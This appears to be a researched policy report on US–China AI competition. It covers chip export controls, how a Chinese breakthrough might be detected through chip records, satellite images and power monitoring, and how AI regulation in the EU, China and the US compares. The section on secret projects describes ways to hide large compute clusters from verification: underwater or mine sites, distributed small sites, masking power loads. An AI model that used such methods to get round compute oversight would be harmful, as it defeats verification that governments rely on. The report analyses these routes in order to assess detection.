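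A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tighter limit in the near term, according to Epoch AI, even after counting Huawei's stockpiled and smuggled memory. A processor without enough fast memory spends much of its time waiting for data. The shortage may ease in 2027 and 2028 if Chinese memory makers learn to mass-produce HBM.

Huawei's chips are also improving. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek researchers found the Ascend 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that the newer 950PR falls between the H100 and the H200, and that Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026. But Nvidia is improving too, and says its new Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell.

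### Have the controls worked or backfired?

Supporters of the controls think that a chip shortage explains much of China's remaining lag. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Founders may find it convenient to blame a foreign government, but smuggling also suggests a shortage. In 2025 smugglers sold about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls, according to a Financial Times investigation summarized in Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Chinese companies would have little reason to buy from smugglers if they could get enough equally good chips at home.

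Critics reply that the controls pushed Chinese companies toward efficient methods, open models and domestic chips. Jin and colleagues looked for this effect by counting how often developers "forked" language-model projects, or made their own copies to modify. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for Chinese-associated projects and by 0.012 for American ones. The difference was largest when new controls restricted access to computing power.

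This is a correlation, and forks measure developers' interest rather than the quality of the resulting models. Chinese policy had also encouraged open and collaborative innovation since 2015, long before the chip controls. Still, the shortage could plausibly have encouraged open release, because a company that lacks the chips to serve everyone can publish its model and let users run it on their own hardware.

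The two views are partly compatible, because companies adapt to a shortage only if it hurts them. They differ over whether China would now have stronger AI if the controls had never existed. DeepSeek V3 doesn't settle the question, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that the first rule failed to block.

The November rule may provide a better test because some Chinese developers depend on rented foreign chips more than others. Its 90-day deadline falls in February 2027. If the more dependent developers fall behind after that, computing power was probably limiting them. If they keep pace without finding other chips, their methods matter more than supporters of the controls believe.

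To show that the controls backfired, critics would need evidence that Chinese methods have become more efficient than American ones. Improvement alone isn't enough, because American companies with plenty of chips have improved their methods too. Critics would also need to show that customers choose Huawei's chips even when they can freely buy Nvidia's. Sales of Nvidia's H200 might have shown this, but Chinese suppliers are under pressure to meet up to 80% of domestic demand, so Chinese purchases are a poor guide to what companies prefer.

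For now, the evidence that limited access to chips holds back Chinese developers is stronger than the evidence that export controls have helped them. That could change if Huawei overcomes its memory shortage, because the controls gave it a large protected market to grow in.

### Slower on average, but still early sometimes

Controls can lengthen the average wait for a Chinese advance without preventing an early one. Using the constant-chance model in Commey's work, the probability that an advance arrives within t months is

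P = 1 − e^(−t/M)

where M is the average wait in months. If the controls double the average wait from 12 months to 24, the chance that the advance arrives within six months falls from 39% to 22%.

China also has several strong laboratories working on many problems. Suppose ten equally likely advances would each surprise Washington. Export controls might then lower the chance that at least one arrives within six months only from 99% to 92%. These invented numbers treat the advances as independent, although a chip shortage would delay many of them together. But the controls would still protect a government worried about any surprise much less than the longer average wait for each advance suggests.

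Controls also protect least against advances that need few chips. DeepSeek, for example, turned V3 into R1 with the equivalent of about three days of computing on the chips it had used to train V3.

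## Could the United States detect a Chinese breakthrough before it was announced?

If China assembled far more computing power for AI, the United States would probably notice a year or more before that computing power produced a new model. It would be much less likely to notice a better training method before a Chinese company released or described it.

### Chip purchases

American officials can track China's chip supply through export licenses, customs records, company accounts and procurement contracts. These records give early warning because a developer needs chips before it can train a model, but they show only what China could do with the chips.

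Each kind of record also misses a lot. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, an American group that investigates illicit trade, examined Chinese contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for $1.7 million. The buyers' academic status helped justify the imports and hid ties to military and intelligence bodies. Many of the restricted Nvidia chips were buried in large orders for other products. Smugglers have probably brought in hundreds of thousands of restricted chips, so the contracts show one method of buying them but not the total.

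Public smuggling cases also give an incomplete picture. Epoch AI assumes that indictments and news reports cover about a quarter of all diverted chips, but the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Officials may know more than the public. For example, the Commerce Department stopped the server maker Supermicro from shipping to one suspicious buyer long before an indictment made the case public.

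A national total also does not show whether any one laboratory has enough chips, which is the more important question according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*.

### Data centers

Satellite images can show where chips are concentrated. Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories by their combination of large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Analysts count the cooling units and measure their fans to estimate how much heat the building can shed, then use that to estimate its power use and number of chips. At a Google building in Nebraska, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

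Huawei's data center at Horinger shows how much warning such images can give. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. Analysts could tell it was running because colored streaks in the images showed its cooling fans turning. By August 2026, the site had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. If all its chips worked on one training run, as efficiently as H100s would, they could complete 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks.

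Satellite images can't show whether a data center is being used to train a model, because it looks much like one that runs models for customers. Epoch AI also often cannot tell which company is using a site.

Public tracking is also weaker in China than in the United States. In December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered about 46% of the world's AI compute, but most of its sites were American. Globaia's *The Build-out* counted only three Chinese sites among the 86 then listed. Epoch AI relies on building permits and company announcements as well as images, but many governments do not put permits online.

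Researchers can find out more by searching Chinese sources directly. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) identified 856 organizations involved in building China's AI data centers, and linked at least 88 of them to the armed forces, the defense industry or groups under American sanctions. Strider sells this kind of intelligence, so it has a reason to stress the danger. American spy agencies presumably find more, but they don't publish it.

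### How large could a secret project be?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) found in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably detect ordinary data centers above about 10 MW, enough power for around 10,000 H100s. One image classifier they cite recognized every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Appearance from above |
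|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-meter container |

These figures assume nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden data center with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips might be impossible to trace to an owner. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster, not evidence that one exists. They also warn that their 10 MW threshold is based on a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

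A developer could use fewer chips by training for longer. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculated that a run of 10²⁷ operations spread over two years would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW, including cooling. If the host site must use at least five times as much power as the hidden chips, only about 50 industrial sites in the United States use enough electricity to mask that load. Most are well-documented places such as refineries and steel mills.

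Two years is probably too long for a developer in today's competition. If it waited, it could start later with better chips and methods and still finish sooner. Parshall uses a formula for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 / (h + s + i)

Here h, s and i are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending, expressed as natural logarithms. Parshall's estimate of two years assumes that a treaty has slowed all three. Parshall puts today's rates of improvement at 1.37-fold a year for hardware and threefold for algorithms, which makes T at most 1/(0.31 + 1.10) years, or about 8.5 months. Growth in spending would shorten it further. To complete 10²⁶ operations in 8.5 months, a developer would need about 11,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed. By Parshall's figures, they would draw about 18 MW, enough for satellites to find the site unless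 the developer disguised it.

The developer could instead divide the work among many small sites. In this kind of distributed training, each site keeps a full copy of the model, trains it separately for a while, and then exchanges updates with the others. A site with 16 H100s would use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. Parshall's 20,000-chip run would need at least 1,250 such sites.

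Parshall thinks an electricity company could find many such sites, because AI chips use power around the clock and most businesses do not. In British Columbia, a utility compared readings from about 9,000 devices to locate cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the theft by more than 80%. But the method requires access to meters and power lines, which American analysts do not have in China, so they would have to rely on satellites, informants or hacking.

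A government could also build a data center underwater or underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents might stay completely hidden once running. Satellites would be more likely to detect it during construction or maintenance, if they were monitoring the shipyards and cable-laying vessels. Frequent repairs during training would be very hard underwater but much easier in a converted mine. The power supply might not reveal the project either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

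The most optimistic estimate, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips if they agreed to inspect each other, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries have no such agreement. Even if they did, missing 1.5% of the roughly two million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025 would leave about 30,000 undetected. That is almost enough to complete 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

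The group calculates that a secret project with so little compute would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. But it says in *Additional research for Plan A* that it still has "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects. The estimate also depends on compute being the main driver of progress, so a project with a much better training method could need far less time.

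### Detecting a new method

A Chinese company could surprise the United States by training an unexpectedly good model in a data center that American analysts had watched for years.

Power readings might reveal a little about what happens inside a data center. Kimpson and colleagues, whom Parshall cites, found that changes in a data center's electricity use over time can show whether it is training a model or answering users. But these readings would not reveal a better training method.

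New methods are also the advances China would most need to overtake the United States. Copying the leaders' methods or learning from their models' outputs mainly helps a developer catch up, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. To get ahead, a developer must improve algorithms and data faster than the leaders do.

Research papers give the best public warning of new methods. DeepSeek described R1's reinforcement learning algorithm 11 months before releasing the model. But an analyst has to recognize which papers matter, and a company can keep its best results secret. Patents are less useful because patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, which is longer than most estimates of how far China trails the United States. Job advertisements can show which skills a company wants, but not whether its research is succeeding.

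Analysts can sometimes infer secret research from a lack of publications. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. If leading researchers at a Chinese AI company suddenly stopped publishing, American analysts could draw a similar conclusion, although the company might only be protecting trade secrets.

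Spies and intercepted messages could reveal unpublished results, and they are the only sources likely to show what a company or government intends. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make electronic spying cheap but will also spread so much disinformation that human sources will become more valuable. But only a few people may understand an important discovery, so an intelligence service may have few people to recruit.

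Human sources can also be wrong or have their own motives, as Sam Altman's story of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" showed. Analysts can check their claims against other evidence. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, for example, compared leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder about Huawei's systems and his own company's computing power with technical papers, supply-chain data and other public information.

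### Models that a company keeps to itself

A Chinese company could use a powerful model internally before anyone outside knew it existed, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks. Moonshot also used an early version of K3 before announcing it. From outside, chips that run a model for the company's own researchers look the same as chips that serve customers.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that a company whose AI had begun to automate its research might have good reasons to stay quiet, such as fear that its government would take control of the model. One objection is that secrecy would slow the company down, because it may need customers' conversations to train a powerful model. That makes years of secrecy less plausible, but even a few weeks or months would matter if each generation of AI was quickly helping to build the next.

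American testers would also learn less about Chinese models if developers stopped publishing the weights. A company that only sells access can limit how much testers use the model and can read their test questions. Alibaba sold access to Qwen3-Max in 2025 without publishing its weights.

The Chinese government might restrict access further. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes two hypothetical policies. In one, Beijing tests models for hacking ability before licensing their release. In the other, it shares the strongest models only with selected organizations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so American testers might have no legal way to use them.

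### Chinese research that Americans watch less

Americans who look only for larger language models could miss a different kind of advance. William Hannas and his colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have studied this possibility for several years. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects research, public statements and government plans in which senior Chinese scientists call it unwise to rely on language models alone to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Wire China reports that influential Chinese policy advisers see current methods as promising but probably inadequate for AGI.

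Some Chinese institutes are acting on these doubts. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes leading state-funded institutes that are exploring embodied AI as a route to AGI. Hannas wants the United States to fund competing approaches too, and says in CSET's *China's Next Level AI Could Overtake US* that "pouring billions more into data centers" is not enough.

There are good reasons to doubt that China's alternatives to language models are close to a breakthrough. Hannas and his coauthors acknowledge that large models still receive a significant part of China's AI investment. The Chinese models that have surprised Americans most, R1 and K3, were both language models. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has also doubted language models for years, so such doubts are not specific to China.

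Leading Chinese companies also seem to want more of the compute and general-purpose models that American companies have. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, told a conference that compute was China's most serious disadvantage and that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies as rushing to build world-class general-purpose models while they compete in other areas.

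Hannas and his colleagues have shown that China is trying several approaches, but not that any alternative is about to succeed. They found much of their evidence in published Chinese sources. The United States could therefore miss less of this work, without new spying, by employing more people who can read Chinese and understand the research.

### What the US government has built

CAISI is the most visible part of the American warning system, and it has become faster. It published its results for Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after Moonshot released the model. For Kimi K3, CAISI and its British counterpart took only a week and published before Moonshot released the weights. But K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a few hacking tests.

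CAISI can test a foreign model only once it has access, which usually means after the company has released the model. It can then correct exaggerated claims about a new Chinese model, but it cannot use these tests to give advance warning of one.

Detecting a Chinese breakthrough before it was announced would fall mainly to the intelligence agencies. The White House's July 2025 AI plan recommended that they prioritize collecting information on foreign frontier AI projects and share it with CAISI, the Energy Department and White House officials. It also called for regular comparisons of how far American and foreign security services had adopted AI. The results are mostly secret, so outsiders can't judge how well this works.

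The defense authorization act for 2026 required the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026, led by the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee's tasks include studying the likely course of advanced AI, including AGI, and assessing what rivals are doing. Its report to Congress is due by the end of January 2027. The committee can help the armed forces prepare for a Chinese advance, but it depends on other agencies to detect one.

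### The case that Chinese AI is easy to watch

Some of these worries may be exaggerated, because Chinese AI companies are unusually open. Most publish their models' weights, and Luong reports that developers had built more than 100,000 modified models from Alibaba's Qwen family by March 2026. American researchers can examine the inner workings of the published models, while Chinese researchers cannot do the same with Claude or GPT.

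Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to show their best work. They compete with one another for users, staff and investors, and a company that hid a better model would give its rivals time to catch up. MiniMax is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so it must also publish its earnings and spending.

This openness makes a long period of secrecy unlikely, but it doesn't guarantee much warning. R1 and K3 both surprised Americans even though their developers had already published many of the methods. Mythos Preview showed that shorter delays can still happen despite competition.

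## Is the United States slower to regulate AI than the European Union and China?

The United States has no national law on advanced AI, while the European Union has a broad one and China has several narrow rules. By that standard, the United States is slower. But American states and regulators acted earlier than many people assume, and most of the European law does not apply yet.

### What the critics say

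Commentators were complaining that the United States was slow to regulate AI before ChatGPT was released. In January 2022, JURIST's *Will Washington Ever Get Around to Regulating Artificial Intelligence?* described a Senate bill as an attempt to reassert American leadership "at a time when other countries appear to be taking the lead." Bailey and Huang, writing for the advocacy group Public Citizen, count China and the EU among the first to regulate AI in the public interest and add that "the U.S. lags." The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* urged American policymakers to advance the AI Bill of Rights, a set of White House principles, "to keep pace." Security Boulevard's *Is America Behind the Ball When It Comes to AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts active regulation in Europe and China with an American approach that is "wait-and-see" at best.

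These writers combine two complaints, that the United States acts late and that it does too little. One can be true without the other, because a government can issue an early rule that changes very little.

### Which date counts

The ranking of the United States, the European Union and China on speed of AI regulation depends on which step is compared: adopting any rule on AI, passing a comprehensive law, imposing duties on the developers of general-purpose models, or punishing violations.

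| Event | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early binding rule on AI | Limits on automated decisions, May 2018 | Labels on synthetic audio and video, January 2020 | California's law on undisclosed bots, July 2019 |
| Comprehensive AI law enters into force | August 2024 | None | None |
| First duties aimed at general-purpose or generative models | August 2025 | August 2023 | January 2024 (federal, repealed a year later) |
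| Authorities can punish breaches of the duties now in force | August 2026 | August 2023 | January 2026 (California) |

The first row depends on a loose definition of AI. Europe's data protection law gave people some protection against important decisions made by software alone, and California banned using bots to mislead people about a sale or a vote. Legislators did not have language models in mind when they wrote either law.

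Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 better measures how quickly each government responded to today's models. China had binding rules on them after eight and a half months, the US government after 14 months, the EU after 32 and California after 37. The federal rule came well before the EU's, but President Trump then removed it.

### Europe's single law

The European Commission's *AI Act* page calls the law the "first-ever legal framework on AI." The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior, and places heavy obligations on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. It requires little or nothing of most other AI systems.

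The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, added one during negotiations, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The law entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its parts apply at different times.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A developer must document how its model works, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk." The developer of such a model must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Luong estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is just above this threshold.

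The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these duties during the first year. It gained that power on August 2, 2026. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) gives the same date for the start of enforcement by the Commission and national authorities. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

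The high-risk rules should have begun applying on the same day, but the EU was not ready. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the law, so companies were waiting for the standards. The two bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and European Parliament Research reports that the rest are still in development.

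The EU therefore postponed the rules through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament approved it in mid-June 2026, and the Council gave final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Rules for AI in hiring, credit and other listed uses moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

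The omnibus weakened parts of the law, but it left the duties on general-purpose models in place and added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who wants strict rules could also object to the delay because it postpones those requirements.

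From the Commission's proposal to the last high-risk rules, the AI Act will have taken more than seven years.

### China's many small rules

China regulates one use of AI at a time. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, a 2023 paper by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, describes how officials write a rule for a particular technology, see where it falls short, and issue another that reuses the same tools. The main author of these rules is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator.

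| Rule | Public draft | In force | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | 6 |
| Synthetic media | January 2022 | January 2023 | 11 |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 |

The first of these rules lets users switch off personalized recommendations and requires companies to register influential algorithms with the CAC. The second covers images, sound and text that software generates or alters, and requires labels on anything that might mislead the public. The 2025 labeling rule also requires companies to put a hidden label in the file's data.

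China based its generative AI rule on registration. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a chatbot that could shape opinion or mobilize people. The Cyberspace Administration of China approved the first group of chatbots, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, at the end of August 2023. By the end of 2024, it had registered 302 generative AI services.

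A 2024 technical standard describes the assessment. The developer must keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a separate forbidden list. It may refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions, so a developer can't pass with a chatbot that avoids every political subject.

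The CAC also relaxed the generative AI rule before issuing it. The April draft made developers responsible for the accuracy of their training data, which no developer training on billions of web pages could guarantee. Under the final version, they must take effective steps to improve accuracy. The final version also exempts models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so the CAC does not review models that laboratories use only for their own research.

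China has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council put one on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but it has not become law, and Chinese officials have continued to add narrower rules.

### America's states, agencies and private agreements

The federal government first imposed binding duties on AI companies through an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report on any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of its safety tests. Reporting began in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. He could do so without Congress, just as Biden had issued it.

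States have passed laws that last longer. In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. Since January 1, 2026, large developers have had to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and send it summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. They may not punish employees who warn of serious danger. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

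New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Republicans in Washington have tried to override state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

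Federal agencies can also act under laws that do not mention AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In January 2021, before the European Commission had proposed the AI Act, the FTC announced a settlement that required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security. However, the agency usually acts after the harm and against one company at a time.

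During 2026 the White House also took more control over new models without a new law. In May, Trump called off the signing of one order, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). He signed a revised version on June 2. The National Security Agency uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before trusted partners receive the model.

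The Washington Times (2026) reported that the order calls this arrangement voluntary and forbids anyone to interpret it as a licensing requirement. But in July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which organizations could use new frontier models. In the same story, a White House official denied that the government approves releases (reprinted in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

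Officials finished a framework for testing models in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

On September 29 the White House announced another order and an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. In December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the six companies that had signed the accord agreed to hire outside safety auditors by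 December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. The promises are voluntary, and none sets a deadline for the auditors to finish.

A group of organizations including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute had told the Senate in September that voluntary promises would not be enough. In their letter, published by signatory ARI (2026), they asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits.

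Congress has written many AI bills but passed no general AI law. Eleven bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals for frontier models that were pending in December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

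- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, relies on independent organizations to evaluate models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with supporters in both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve.

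None of the three would override stronger state laws. That is a change from July, when the original FRONTIER Act proposed uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

### Why the dates mislead

The three governments are trying to prevent different things. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, trace the differences to each place's culture, politics and economy. The EU's AI Act treats AI partly as a product that must be safe and partly as a threat to citizens' rights. A digital lawyer quoted by Barfield (2025), in *The global race for AI*, says that "respecting citizens is at the heart of European regulation," in contrast to the United States and China.

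China's early rules were mainly about controlling information. Sheehan traces the rule on recommendation algorithms to the Communist Party's alarm in 2017 that news apps, rather than the Party, were deciding what people read. Officials later added protections for groups such as delivery workers whose schedules depend on an algorithm. Many of the 31 risks in the 2024 standard are political, and others concern discrimination, business secrets and personal rights. None is about AI escaping human control. California's SB 53 covers that danger but not political speech, which the US Constitution would prevent the state from restricting as China does.

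Americans who envy how quickly China regulated AI may therefore be envying a censorship rule. It would make little sense to call the United States three years late because it does not check chatbots for disloyalty.

Governments also make rules by different procedures, and the slower ones give the people affected more chance to object. The CAC can issue a regulation without a legislative vote, and companies can't easily challenge it in court. The AI Act needed agreement between an elected parliament and ministers from 27 countries. An American law must pass both houses of Congress and usually needs the president's signature, and opponents can then sue to stop it.

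Counting from the published draft also makes the Chinese system look faster than it is. Officials had worried about recommendation algorithms for about four years before the CAC released its draft, so the whole process took longer than the six months in the table. European timelines usually start with the Commission's formal proposal, which likewise leaves out years of preparation.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, warns against judging Chinese policy by a single moment. Her 2024 book *High Wire*, about China's control of technology companies, describes long periods of loose regulation that end in sudden crackdowns when top leaders change their priorities. Someone who looked at China in 2021, when the government was punishing its largest internet companies, would have formed a very different impression from someone who looked in 2024.

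Zhang, a leading expert on Chinese law, also doubts that China's AI rules do much to protect the public. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that the rules look strict but officials apply them leniently to help the industry grow. She thinks this leniency could cause a regulatory lag and serious accidents in China, which American critics cite as an example of fast regulation.

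Her argument applies better to safety than to political content. The CAC enforces its content rules energetically, and in the first stage of a 2025 campaign it reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products. A company that wants to keep operating in China has strong reasons to pass the political tests, but much weaker reasons to look for dangers the tests leave out.

Technology can also outpace a law before the law takes effect. Deccan Herald reported in late 2023 that European officials were "caught off guard" by how AI developed. They had spent two years negotiating a law organized around specific uses, and then had to make it cover general-purpose chatbots. China had the same problem. The CAC issued its final rule on synthetic media on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The agency published a new draft less than five months later, while the EU spent another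 year finishing its law.

California acted later than the European Union and China, and the main duties in its law, SB 53, may not cover some of the best models in the world. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Anthropic used fewer for most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier. If Anthropic's count includes all later training, the main duties do not apply to those models. The European threshold is ten times lower and would probably include them.

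### A fairer comparison

A useful comparison would look at rules with the same purpose. It would cover what they require of developers today, whether anyone outside the company checks compliance, what happens to a company that disobeys, and how quickly the government can correct a rule that no longer fits.

Labeling AI-generated content is one of the few things all three have tried to require. China has required labels on some synthetic audio and video since January 2020. It extended the requirement in January 2023 and added hidden labels in September 2025. The EU's main requirement and California's law were both set for August 2026. China was clearly first, and Congress has not passed an equivalent law.

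The order is different for catastrophic risk from frontier models. The EU and California both impose binding duties, and European fines can be far larger. China reviews chatbots before their release, but mainly for other dangers. The US government may know more about unreleased American models than any other government does, because companies give it early access. It can also act within days, as it did when it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. But it has no published rule that sets out what a developer must do and also binds the next administration.

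By this measure, the United States lags in national law. A developer can withdraw from the White House accord, and nobody outside the government can check whether officials apply a secret test consistently. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the head of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no independent expert can catch a mistake. Americans harmed by AI hiring tools also have less protection than Europeans are due to get in December 2027, except in states with their own laws.

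Slower US regulation matters more for the federal government than for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell their models in Europe, so they have to follow the AI Act there. They must report serious incidents to European and Californian officials, but the federal government depends largely on what the companies agree to share.

Passing a bill would not close the gap immediately, because most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, as Hashim and colleagues note. If Congress passed it by the end of January 2027, those parts would begin at the end of July 2028, a few days before the last of Europe's high-risk rules.

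## Would regulating AI at home hand the lead to China?

Many American politicians and investors oppose a national law on advanced AI because they think it would help China overtake the United States. Their argument holds only if four claims are all true: rules delay American developers, China does not delay its own, the delay is longer than the American lead, and losing the lead does serious harm. The argument is weak against the rules that American developers face now, but much stronger against some of the rules that Congress is considering.

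### From facial recognition to Kimi K3

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, made this argument to the US Senate in 2018, when senators questioned him about the misuse of Facebook users' data. He accepted that companies should get special consent for facial recognition, but said they still had to be able to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors," according to VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook's biggest problems*. Facebook shut down its facial recognition system in 2021.

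In 2024 a website warned that California's SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests before the release of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI." The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the site, Transformer reports. Eric Schmidt and Joe Tsai then put the American lead at about two years or more. If they were right, the tests would have had to delay American developers by about two years to give China the lead.

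The argument returned in 2025, during the campaign for a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group, who called the moratorium "important in the race against China," and advertisements that warned against letting China "get the upper hand." Senator Ted Cruz wanted to beat China through innovation, without "European style regulations." The Senate rejected the moratorium.

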